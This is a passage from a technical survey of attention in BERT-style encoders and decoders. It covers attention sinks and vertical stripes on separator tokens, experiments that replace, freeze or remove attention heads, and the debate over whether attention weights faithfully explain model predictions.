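to the score that token $i$ gives it. If $q_i\cdot w_d$ is positive and similar for all tokens, a large $m_j$ raises the whole column of token $j$, which is a vertical stripe.

Puccetti and colleagues find that outlier values in both dimensions correlate with how often a token occurs in the training data, which would help explain why the stripes fall on separators, full stops and commas. But this correlation is strongest in the early layers for dimension 308 and in the middle layers for dimension 381. It is weaker near the output, where outlier values still correlate with attention even without special tokens. The frequency explanation therefore fits the middle layers better than the final ones.

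To test whether frequency causes the outliers, the researchers pre-trained three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text.

| Training text | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| [SEP] only at the end of each 256-token block | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| [SEP] after every sentence, half of the common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

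Making common words rarer nearly removed the effect, but making [SEP] about ten times rarer did not, and the remaining outlier became more damaging. This suggests that the overall distribution of words matters more than the separator.

The replacement also damaged the text and produced a weaker model, which the researchers acknowledge may explain part of the result. They measured accuracy rather than attention, so the experiment supports a causal link from frequency to outliers but not from outliers to stripes. They also found outliers in a vision transformer, whose image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary with common and rare entries.

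### A shared drift of queries and keys

In a study of anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's vectors to point in similar directions, Godey and colleagues examined each head's average query and key as a possible source of sharper attention. When they added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained BERT layer, its attention scores moved away from zero and its attention became sharper. Across the MultiBERT training snapshots, each head's average query and key gradually lined up, mostly in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones.

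The effect of this drift on attention is clearer if the score is split into parts. With $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ for the average query and key,

$$q_i\cdot k_j = \bar q\cdot\bar k + (q_i-\bar q)\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot(k_j-\bar k) + (q_i-\bar q)\cdot(k_j-\bar k)$$

The first two terms are the same for every $j$, so softmax cancels them, and even a large $\bar q\cdot\bar k$ can't sharpen attention by itself. The third term depends only on the token that receives attention and produces a stripe. The last term depends on both tokens and lets a head link a verb with its object.

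Drift in opposite directions, as in MultiBERT's last layers, could therefore produce a stripe if one token's key does not drift with the others. If ordinary tokens get a scaled score of −8 from the average query and one exceptional token gets 0, the exceptional token receives 96% of the attention in a row of 128 tokens. [SEP] or a full stop might be such a token, but Godey and colleagues averaged over all tokens, so we cannot tell from their data.

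They report only a correlation between the drift and the sharpening, and they mention that the causation could run the other way, with training favouring sharp attention and this making the vectors drift. They also don't claim that sharp attention requires drift.

The query and key matrices can be combined into a single matrix $M$, so that the score between two token vectors is $x_i^\top M x_j$. Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024) argue in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* that attention localises on few tokens when the eigenvalues of $M$ vary little. In the extreme case, $M$ is a positive multiple of the identity matrix and the score is proportional to $x_i\cdot x_j$. Among vectors of equal length, every token then scores highest with itself, so the rows peak along the diagonal. A vertical stripe requires all tokens to score higher with vectors along a shared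 direction. This can happen when $M = u w^\top$, which has at most one nonzero eigenvalue and gives the score $(x_i\cdot u)(w\cdot x_j)$. The theory therefore seems better suited to explaining peaks in general than the vertical ones in BERT.

### Attention sinks as the closest parallel

Decoders provide more evidence about when such peaks arise, because researchers have trained many of them under controlled conditions. Gu and colleagues found that the sink on the first token appears only after effective optimisation on enough data. They compare the sink to a bias in the keys that stores surplus attention and may contribute nothing to the values. Such a bias belongs to the third term of the split above.

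In a trained decoder, the sink begins abruptly at a certain depth. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token is low until around layer 2, where both it and the length of that token's vector jump. The paper treats the long vector as the trigger, but the fact that both jumps occur at the same layer doesn't by itself establish that.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks protect a deep model from over-mixing, in which attention repeatedly averages token vectors until they become alike. If every layer replaced each vector with an equal blend of itself and the average of the text, the difference between two tokens would halve at each layer, leaving only 1/4,096 of it after 12 layers. A head avoids this by attending to a nearly empty token. *Value Residual Learning* offers some indirect support, since its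 untrained decoder had very similar token vectors and no concentrated attention.

Experiments with the start token suggest that position matters more than the token itself. When a decoder always saw a special start token first in training, removing that token afterwards also removed the attention sink. With the other arrangements of the training data, a sink still formed at the first position. Training determines what the sink relies on, but a sink of some kind appears hard to avoid.

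The over-mixing argument does not depend on the model being a decoder, and BERT's upper layers do mix in relatively little context. But the argument does not predict which token an encoder's attention will peak on. A direct test would be to pre-train BERT without separators and see whether the stripes move to [CLS] or to full stops.

Papers describe a similar pattern in encoders other than the original BERT. *What are you sinking?* (2025) reports that heads in early layers specialise in the opening special token and heads in later layers in the closing one, both in BERT and in the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa. *JTCSE* (2025) observes heavy attention to [SEP] and final punctuation in the deeper layers of BERT-like models. It treats this as a defect because the heavy attention leaves less for [CLS], whose vector many systems use to represent the sentence.

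A sink can also contribute to the model's computation. *Attention Sinks* (2025) constructs a two-layer model in which all tokens after a [SEP] attend only to it. The separator's value vector adds the same mark to each of them, and the second layer uses this mark to select which tokens to average. The weights were set by hand for a proof, so the example shows that a stripe on [SEP] could serve this purpose, but not that BERT's stripes do.

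### Removing the sink

If peaks arise because a head must spend its full weight, a head that can spend less should not need them. One way to allow this is to add a learned constant to the denominator of the softmax. With scores $s_j$ and a learned number $b$, the new weight is

$$\tilde\alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z+e^{b}}=\alpha_j\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+e^{b}},\qquad Z=\sum_{l}e^{s_l}$$

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) uses this identity to prove that the constant acts exactly like a gate that multiplies all the ordinary weights by a number between 0 and 1. The gate closes when all the scores are low compared with $b$. Setting $b=0$ adds 1 to the denominator, a change that *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) traces to a 2023 proposal by Miller. In that case, the gate is 99% open if 128 tokens all score 0, and 10% open if they all score −7. At −7, the head has almost no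 effect, even though its attention isn't concentrated on any token.

Another way is to keep the softmax and gate the output. In the version Fesser and colleagues use, the head multiplies each number in its output by a value between 0 and 1 that it computes from the token's own vector. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarises experiments by Qiu and colleagues, who introduced this gate in decoders with up to 15 billion parameters. A separate gate for each head reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and reduced the largest activations in the network from about 1,053 to about 94.

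A gate shared by all heads also reduced the largest activations, but it left 30.1% of attention on the first token. Large activations and sinks are therefore partly independent, at least in decoders. This weakens the case that extreme values, whether outlier dimensions or one very long token vector, are the sole cause of the stripes.

Changing the value vectors can also make the sink much weaker. *Value Residual Learning* adds the first layer's value vectors to those of later layers, which prevents the first token's value vectors from becoming very short. The proposed explanation is that short value vectors and high attention reinforce each other, because attending to a token with short value vectors changes the output little, and shortening the value vectors of a heavily attended token reduces its unwanted effect on the output.

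Gu and colleagues removed the normalisation altogether by using sigmoid attention, in which each weight lies between 0 and 1 but the weights need not sum to 1. Their sigmoid-attention decoders, with up to 1 billion parameters, formed no sinks. Together with the gating results, this is good evidence that softmax normalisation is a large part of the cause of sinks in decoders. The closest equivalent for text encoders is the work of Bondarenko and colleagues on BERT, which mainly targeted extreme activations rather than the stripes.

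## Experiments that replace, freeze or remove attention patterns

If a head's attention hardly depends on the text, replacing it with a fixed pattern should do little harm. Some researchers have tried this in trained models, and others have trained models with fixed patterns from the start. The outcome depends on what replaces the original attention weights and on whether the model can adjust afterwards.

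### Three ways to switch off a head

Setting a head's output to zero removes the head altogether. Uniform attention gives each of the $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$, so the head still adds the average of their value vectors. Replacing the attention matrix with its mean over many texts keeps the head's typical pattern and removes only its variation from text to text.

These replacements have very different effects on a head that contributes almost nothing to the output. Suppose every token puts 0.9 of its attention on [SEP], whose value vector is zero, and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining 127 tokens. Let $m$ be the average contribution vector of those 127 tokens.

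| What replaces the attention weights | What the head adds to each token |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original head) | $0.10\,m$ |
| Zero output | $0$ |
| Uniform attention | $0.99\,m$ |
| Mean matrix, [SEP] always in the same position | $0.10\,m$ |
| Mean matrix, [SEP] equally likely to be anywhere | $0.99\,m$ |

Uniform attention makes this head's output about ten times as long, while zeroing that output changes little. Harm from uniform attention therefore doesn't show that a head has to respond to the text, since it may only need to keep its attention on an empty token. The last two rows show that a mean attention matrix preserves the head's behavior only if [SEP] stays in the same position.

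### Replacing every head with its average

Hassid and colleagues applied mean matrices to the base and large versions of three encoders: BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They call the method PAPA. For each head $h$, they averaged the attention matrices $A_i^h$ over a set $D$ of unlabelled texts,

$$C^h=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}A_i^h$$

and then used $C^h$ in place of the head's own weights for every input. The tokens still exchange information, but in fixed proportions.

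The researchers first moved the final separator, [SEP], to the last position of the input, after the padding that brings short texts to a common length. In inputs with two sentences, they placed the other [SEP] in the middle. This meant cutting some text from fewer than 0.2% of the inputs on one task, MNLI.

Averaging then preserves attention to [SEP] but still blurs attention to full stops and commas, because their positions vary from text to text. PAPA could therefore impair even a head that applies the same punctuation rule to every text.

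Hassid and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a probe on its outputs, because fine-tuning would have changed the encoder's weights and so tested something different. For classification, the probe learns a weighted combination of the token vectors in each layer, joins the results from all layers and passes them through a small network. For tasks that label each word, it joins that word's vectors from all layers.

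The six English tasks were MNLI (inference), SST-2 (sentiment), MRPC (paraphrase), CoLA (whether a sentence is acceptable English), named entity recognition and part-of-speech tagging. Replacing every head lowered scores by 8% on average relative to the original models, and by no more than 20% according to the paper. Hassid and colleagues conclude that pre-trained encoders rely only moderately on input-dependent attention.

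### How much of attention's benefit survives

A small drop can also mean that a task needs little attention of any kind. The paper provides a way to check this, because it also gives scores for RoBERTa-base with the output of every head set to zero. The share of attention's benefit that the constant matrices keep is

$$\frac{\text{score with mean matrices}-\text{score with zeros}}{\text{original score}-\text{score with zeros}}$$

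| Task | Zeros | Mean matrices | Original | Drop from original | Share of benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 34% | 58% |
| MRPC | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 4% | 40% |
| SST-2 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 4% | 64% |
| MNLI | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 12% | 25% |
| Entity recognition | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 3% | 91% |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0% | 100% |

Removing attention entirely lowers the scores by only 26% on average, and by less than 20% on four of the six tasks. The small drops on those four tasks are almost no evidence of whether the model uses attention, because the probe itself combines all the words of a text, and a single word such as "terrible" is often enough to identify the sentiment of a review.

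The relative drop on CoLA is 34%, well above the stated maximum of 20%. In RoBERTa-large, the CoLA score falls by 36%, from 0.53 to 0.34. The stated maximum would hold for absolute differences, which are 0.16 and 0.19, or for each model's average over the tasks. CoLA is also scored differently from the other tasks, as a correlation on which guessing gets 0, so an average of relative drops over the six tasks is hard to interpret.

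The last column separates the tasks better than the average does. In entity recognition, the probe receives only one word's vectors at a time, so all information about context must come through attention. The constant matrices supply most of it, probably because the neighbouring words are the most useful ones. MNLI requires deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the words to be compared are in different positions in each example. On this task, the constant matrices keep only about a quarter of attention's benefit. The scores are reported to only two decimals, so the true share on MNLI could be between 17% and 33%.

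Hassid and colleagues also tried a matrix that needs no data, in which attention declines with distance from the current token. It scored 0.77 on entity recognition but only 0.08 on CoLA, no better than zeros. The mean matrices did better on every task, so each head's average pattern contains something useful beyond a general preference for nearby words. Because that pattern is the same for every text, this is good evidence that some attention structure is both learned and independent of the input. However, some of the advantage may arise because the frozen weights were trained together with these heads, so outputs close to the usual ones disrupt the model less.

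When the researchers used the labelled data to adjust the mean matrices, the CoLA score rose to 0.34 and the MNLI score to 0.72, still well short of 0.47 and 0.78. They note that their results are a lower bound on what the best constant matrices could achieve, so better matrices might narrow the gap.

The choice of text for the averages hardly mattered, since matrices averaged over MNLI gave scores within 0.01 of those averaged over each task's own data. The heads may still vary with the input, because an average over thousands of texts can be stable even when the individual matrices differ widely.

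### Half the heads, better models and masked words

To replace only some of the heads, Hassid and colleagues needed an order. They gave each head a mixture of its own attention and its mean matrix,

$$B_i^h=\lambda^h A_i^h+(1-\lambda^h)\,C^h$$

and learned the number $\lambda^h$, between 0 and 1, together with the probe. They then discarded the mixtures and fully replaced the heads with the smallest $\lambda^h$. Replacing half of the heads in this way caused no major loss in almost all cases, and BERT-base and DeBERTa-large sometimes improved slightly. The labels of each task determined which heads went, so the result means that a well-chosen half is expendable for a given task. On MNLI, replacing the heads in the reverse order did worse than any other order, including a random one.

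Encoders with higher original scores lost more when all heads were made constant, which the researchers take as a sign that better models make more use of attention. The RoBERTa results fit this interpretation. With every head zeroed, the base and large versions score within 0.01 of each other on all six tasks. With mean matrices, the large version scores slightly lower than the base version on SST-2 (0.85 against 0.87) and MNLI (0.68 against 0.69), although it originally scores higher on both. But the comparison covers only six models from three families, and the large versions have twice as many layers in which the effects of replacement can build up.

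Masked-word prediction suffered more than the other tasks. Its score was the negative logarithm of perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the right word. The score started at around −2 for the three base models and fell by 1 to 1.5. With natural logarithms, perplexity rose from about 7 to between 20 and 33.

Hassid and colleagues suggest that these models are so specialised in masked-word prediction, their training task, that they tolerate changes to it poorly. In support, they tested ELECTRA, an encoder that learns to detect replaced words instead. Its score fell by only 0.44. But it started at −3.51, about where the worst-affected of the other models ended up, so it had much less room to fall. A simpler possible explanation is that a masked token carries no information about its own identity, so the model has to get it from the context through attention.

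### Disabling and removing heads in fine-tuned BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in fine-tuned BERT-base by making their attention uniform. On every task, disabling some heads improved the score. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 percentage points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC, and on MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head gave a small gain on average. Disabling the whole first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2 points. On QNLI and MNLI, disabling a layer lowered scores by up to 0.2 points.

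The gains are weaker evidence than the absence of large losses. RTE has only about 2,700 examples, and the scores come from the validation portion, where a few changed answers can produce a difference of this size. Picking the best of 144 heads or 12 layers on the same data also favours lucky results.

The experiment showed that attention that looks meaningful may not matter to a task. Two of BERT's heads tend to link words that play related roles in a described event, such as a person and the emotion they feel, but disabling either one did not reduce accuracy on any of the tasks. The models for STS-B and RTE both relied on one head in layer 2 and one in layer 4. These heads give high weights to words that occur in both sentences, so their attention has to change with the text.

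In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI and from a large English-to-French translation model by setting the heads' outputs to zero. Most of BERT's heads could be removed individually with little effect on accuracy. In the translation model's encoder, removing a single head made a significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and for half of those 8, it improved the translations.

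Such results can arise from redundancy. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one is harmless and removing both is not. Michel and colleagues therefore also removed heads cumulatively, in order of an importance score:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\,o_h(x)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial o_h(x)}\right|$$

Here $o_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ on input $x$ and $L$ is the loss. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank to zero. A head with a near-zero output gets a low score however peaked its attention is, even though the gradient alone can be large for such a head.

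About 40% of BERT's heads (roughly 58 of 144) could be removed before accuracy fell sharply, compared with 20% in the translation model. Most of BERT's heads can be removed individually with little effect, but removing all of those heads together would damage the model. Removing a head tests whether the model needs it, which is different from whether its attention stays constant across texts. The model may need a head with fixed attention and not need one whose attention varies with every text.

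### What happens in the upper layers

In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) tested BERT-base one layer at a time, using brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, one word every half second. For each layer, they fitted a linear model to predict brain activity from that layer's vectors, and tested whether the predictions could identify which of two passages a person was reading.

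They then made attention uniform in a single layer and repeated the test with that layer's vectors. Layers 1 to 6 predicted brain activity better than before when BERT received up to 25 words of context. The deeper layers predicted it worse, except for the output layer, with the largest drop at layer 11.

Toneva and Wehbe also ran 13 grammar tests, because a model could predict brain activity better without processing language better. In most of the tests, BERT must choose the correct verb form for a masked position, such as "is" rather than "are" in "the game that the guard hates is bad". The table shows the average effect over the 13 tests, calculated from the published accuracies.

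| Layer with uniform attention | Average change in accuracy (points) | Largest loss on one test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 3 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 7 |
| 6 | +0.3 | 5 |
| 11 | −2.3 | 7 |

The paper reports significant improvements on 8 of the 13 tests, but this total includes every test that improved with any of the altered lower layers. Altering any one of these layers doesn't improve BERT much overall. Altering layer 11 does more consistent harm, lowering accuracy on 11 of the 13 tests.

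Toneva and Wehbe made attention uniform by setting the query and key matrices to zero, but they also replaced each head's value matrix with the identity matrix, so the damage in deep layers could come from losing the learned value matrices. Even if the change in attention weights caused the damage, uniform attention would also harm heads that only need to keep their attention on [SEP].

Michel and colleagues zeroed all but the best head in BERT, one layer at a time. In layers 9 to 12, accuracy on MNLI changed by −0.96, +0.07, −0.19 and −0.12 points. The change was not statistically significant in any layer of the model. The average loss was about the same in the upper four layers (0.30 points) as in the lower eight (0.26). Each of the last three layers can therefore be reduced to one head with little effect on this task, at least while the other layers stay intact.

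The no-op hypothesis would explain both results, since zeroing an idle head would change little, while flattening its attention would change a lot. But the tasks also differ. MNLI requires one judgement per sentence pair after fine-tuning, while the grammar tests require pre-trained BERT to predict a word. Testing each change on the same layers and the same task would show which difference explains the results.

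Hassid and colleagues also compared depths by replacing RoBERTa-base's heads in layer order on MNLI, once from the first layer upwards and once from the last layer downwards. Both orders did worse than choosing heads by $\lambda^h$ at every fraction replaced. The researchers plot the two orders but don't discuss which did less harm. The comparison would favour starting at the top, because replacing the upper heads first leaves the lower layers' vectors unchanged for the probe to read directly, while replacing the lower heads first alters everything above them. PAPA is therefore not well suited to showing how much the upper layers rely on input-dependent attention.

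### Models trained with fixed patterns

A model trained with fixed attention can adapt its other weights to that attention. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) trained translation models that replaced learned attention in the encoder with seven predefined patterns, based on known properties of self-attention. You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) also studied translation, using hard-coded Gaussian patterns, in which attention weights follow a bell curve over positions.

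Other models use patterns with no linguistic motivation. Synthesizer (Tay and colleagues, 2021) mixes tokens in learned or random proportions. Dong and colleagues (2025) studied random attention that does not depend on the input. Li and colleagues cite four studies, including these two, as evidence that useful computation can persist without standard attention. Hassid and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from FNet, which mixes tokens with a Fourier transform, and from gMLP and FLASH, which learn a constant matrix. These models show that pre-training without attention can give competitive results.

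A random fixed attention pattern can work without being meaningful because it still moves information between positions. The value matrices and feed-forward networks can learn to encode information so that later layers can recover the useful parts from the mixture.

These models show that a task can be learned with some or all of the attention weights held constant. They are not evidence that BERT learned such a solution, because BERT was trained with input-dependent attention throughout, and its other weights may depend on the output of that attention.

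### Freezing heads during training

Li and colleagues measured how much this opportunity to adapt matters. Halfway through training their 124-million-parameter decoder, they selected the 36 heads (a quarter of the total) whose attention varied least across inputs, and replaced each head's attention with a fixed pattern fitted to its mean attention matrix. The other heads computed attention as usual, and the frozen heads' value and output weights kept training.

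Over three training runs, freezing raised the final perplexity by 0.77% on average, from 23.86 to 24.05. Freezing half of the heads raised it by 2.5%. In a single run of a larger model, with about a billion parameters, freezing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.51%. In one run of the small model, the timing of the freezing had a much larger effect.

| Training completed before freezing | Updates remaining | Increase in final perplexity |
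|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,750 | 0.72% |
| 40% | 3,000 | 0.72% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.66% |
| 60% | 2,000 | 0.71% |
| 75% | 1,250 | 0.94% |
| 100% | 0 | 8.17% |

Freezing a quarter of the heads after training hurt performance about 12 times as much as freezing a quarter halfway through. The differences between 25% and 60% are too small to interpret, because separate runs vary by a similar amount.

Measurements just after freezing show the adaptation directly. Freezing at the midpoint immediately raised perplexity by about 5.1%, but after 2,500 more updates it was only 0.67% above that of the ordinary model. The immediate increase was also a poor predictor of the final one. Freezing a different set of 36 heads, chosen to disturb the layers' outputs as little as possible, raised perplexity by only 4.1% at first but left it 0.79% higher in the end.

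### From "replaceable" to "unused"

The loss right after a replacement shows how much the trained model depends on the original attention while its other weights stay the same. Further training lets those weights adjust to compensate, so the loss that remains shows how much the model still needs that attention, and a small one doesn't mean the attention was unused before. At the end of the small decoder's training, freezing even the quarter of heads whose attention varied least raised perplexity by 8.2%.

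The immediate loss can exaggerate a head's importance, because later layers receive vectors unlike those in training, and their errors may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information. PAPA falls between the two cases, because the encoder cannot adapt, but the probe trains on the altered vectors and can learn to use whatever information remains in any layer. PAPA's 8% average drop therefore shows how much useful information survives for these tasks, and probably understates how much replacement disrupts the encoder's own processing.

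Adaptation also makes the choice of replacement pattern less important. In one run, Li and colleagues compared five kinds of fixed pattern at the midpoint, including one with random preferences for positions and distances. With a quarter of the heads frozen, all five raised perplexity by 0.66% to 0.78%. In another comparison, over three runs, removing the low-variance heads raised perplexity by 0.81%, while freezing them at their mean patterns raised it by 0.66%. The heads were easy to freeze mostly for the same reasons that they were easy to remove.

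Yet a head can improve a model's accuracy even when its attention weights are frozen. Li and colleagues trained several versions of the small decoder to recall values paired with earlier keys, using texts with eight pairs, and then tested them on texts with 64. The version with frozen heads answered 54.4% of the queries correctly, compared with 26.2% for ordinary attention and 29.0% for a model without those heads. The results varied considerably between runs, but the frozen version beat the one without the heads in all three.

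Li and colleagues also froze heads in a pre-trained model, Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads, without training it further. Freezing the 10% of heads with the lowest variance reduced accuracy by an average of 0.37 percentage points over five tests, with changes on individual tests between −1.13 and +0.33. Freezing 20% reduced average accuracy by 1.79 points, and freezing 30% by 4.79. The choice of heads mattered, since freezing 10% chosen by the KL measure instead of variance reduced accuracy by 3.27 points.

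Of the 115 heads frozen at the 10% level, 37 were in the first 12 layers, 31 in the middle 12 and 47 in the last 12. An even spread would put about 38 in each third, so the upper layers of this decoder contain slightly more than their share of the low-variance heads. In the small decoder, most were near the input. Li and colleagues did not measure the loss from freezing each third separately, so the small loss applies to the whole set. The method also does not carry over directly to BERT, because its separators change position from text to text unless researchers fix them in place, as in PAPA.

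## Tests of attention as an explanation of predictions

Attention weights are often used to explain a model's predictions. For example, a plot may shade the words of a film review by the attention they receive, and readers take the darkest word as the cause of the prediction. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model used to reach its prediction, and plausible if it makes sense to people. The dispute over whether attention weights are faithful explanations began in 2019 with models much simpler than BERT. Most were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward, with a single attention layer on top.

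### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly tested a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. The attention layer gives each vector a weight, and the model predicts from the weighted average. The model therefore produces one row of weights per text, whereas BERT-base produces 144 matrices.

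If the attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient, or how strongly the prediction responds to the word while the attention stays fixed. Another is leave-one-out, the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the weights and each measure, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The simple encoder processes each word separately, so its vectors contain no context.

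| Task | BiLSTM attention and gradients | BiLSTM attention and leave-one-out | Simple encoder's attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, negative film reviews | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb, negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Anemia, acute cases | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| CNN, questions about news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace suggest that the BiLSTM agrees less because each of its vectors can contain information from every word. A weight on the vector at "waste" may therefore also be a weight on information from other words.

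Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to produce different predictions. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights peaked on "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction the same. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

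As expected, sharply peaked weights were harder to replace without changing the prediction much, but only slightly. In every dataset, many texts with a high maximum weight had a very different set of weights that gave almost the same prediction. The clearest exception was patients whom the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few words in their records are enough to identify the condition.

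### Removing the largest weights first

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes. In the recurrent models whose last attention layer assigns weights to whole sentences, they compared removing the highest weight with removing a random one. Neither removal changed the decision in 84.2% to 89.6% of test texts, depending on the dataset. This could reflect redundancy in the text, since several sentences of a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

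They then removed attention weights one at a time until the model's decision changed. If the size of a weight is a good guide to its importance, removing the largest weights first should change the decision quickly. This usually took fewer removals than a random order, but removing weights in order of their gradients often took fewer still. In 10 of 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the order by size on more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

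The encoder made a large difference here too. Decisions changed sooner when each word's vector contained information only from nearby words, and sooner still when it contained no context. Without an encoder, attention ranked importance about as well as gradients, or better.

### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace treated the weights as separate from the model. The attention layer was trained together with the other layers, but Jain and Wallace searched for new weights for one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

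"Attention is not not Explanation" first checked whether the tasks need attention. Replacing the learned attention weights with uniform ones lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. A task on which attention hardly matters is a poor test of whether attention explains predictions, so the paper dropped both news datasets.

Next, they trained a second model, $a$, to match the predictions of the original model, $b$, while attending differently, using the loss

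$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. This adversary has to work for all texts with one set of parameters, which is much harder than searching for new weights text by text.

Finally, they used each model's attention weights to guide a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify informative words, the network should predict well.

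| Weights that guide the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. It performed poorly with the adversary's weights, except on the anemia task, where those weights had stayed closer to the LSTM's.

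Two other papers support this defence. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such adversaries for question answering and inference, but could not get them to attend differently. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports research finding that attention was essential for explaining models that compare two texts, and that its weights closely matched human judgements.

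The defence is better evidence that the attention weights are useful than that they are faithful. On IMDb, the adversary that guided the simple network so badly had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902. Its attention differed from the original's by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.693. A model can therefore classify reviews equally well with very different attention, because an LSTM's vector at an uninformative word may contain information from the informative ones. The simple network has no access to that information. The guiding test shows that the original weights fall on informative words, but not that the LSTM relied on those words in proportion to their weights.

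Agreement with human judgements is evidence that an explanation is plausible. Failing to train an adversary doesn't prove that none exists, and Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. Defending attention as plausible also helps little with BERT's vertical heads, since few people would accept a separator token as the reason a review is negative.

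### A position is not a word

These results do not transfer directly to BERT, which has many heads in each layer and residual connections around them. However, Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's vectors mix information from many words, and this problem also arises in a deep encoder.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to measure this mixing in BERT-base on 408 sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens. After the first layer, a median of 30.6% of a token's vector came from its own input word. This share fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, another word contributed more than the token's own word for 30% of tokens.

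Even 10.7% is about six times an equal share among 58 tokens, although these gradient-based percentages, like other gradient measures, are not exact shares of content. A linear projection of the last layer's vectors, followed by a search for the nearest input vector, recovered the original word 93% of the time. A vector in the upper layers therefore still identifies its word, although most of its content comes from elsewhere. A head in layer 11 that peaks at the position of "terrible" may be taking in "not" from the phrase "not terrible".

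### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's attention weights are not identifiable from its output, in the sense that different weights can give exactly the same output. Each output has 64 numbers, and the weights must sum to 1, so an alternative row of weights has to satisfy at most 65 independent equations. In a text of 128 tokens, each row has 128 weights, which leaves at least 63 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output.

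A head with value vectors of length 1 shows how this works. Let the values be 1 for [SEP], 0 for "dogs" and 2 for "bark". Then

$$0.80\cdot 1+0.10\cdot 0+0.10\cdot 2 \;=\; 0.02\cdot 1+0.49\cdot 0+0.49\cdot 2 \;=\; 1$$

The first row of weights has a strong peak on [SEP] and the second has almost no weight there, but every later layer receives the same number in either case.

The proof guarantees that alternatives exist, but not that they differ much from the original weights. Brunner and colleagues note that a row with nearly all its weight on one token can change only slightly, because the other tokens' weights are already close to zero and can barely decrease. If one token has all the weight, an alternative exists only if that token's value vector is a weighted average of the others, as it is in the example. The head's queries and keys might also be unable to produce the alternative. *More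 Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) defines weights as unidentifiable only if the queries and keys can produce an alternative.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of each row that has no effect on the output, and call what remains effective attention. In the example, both rows reduce to (0.2, 0, 0.4). These numbers don't sum to 1, and in other cases some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, efficient attention, whose weights are again a probability distribution.

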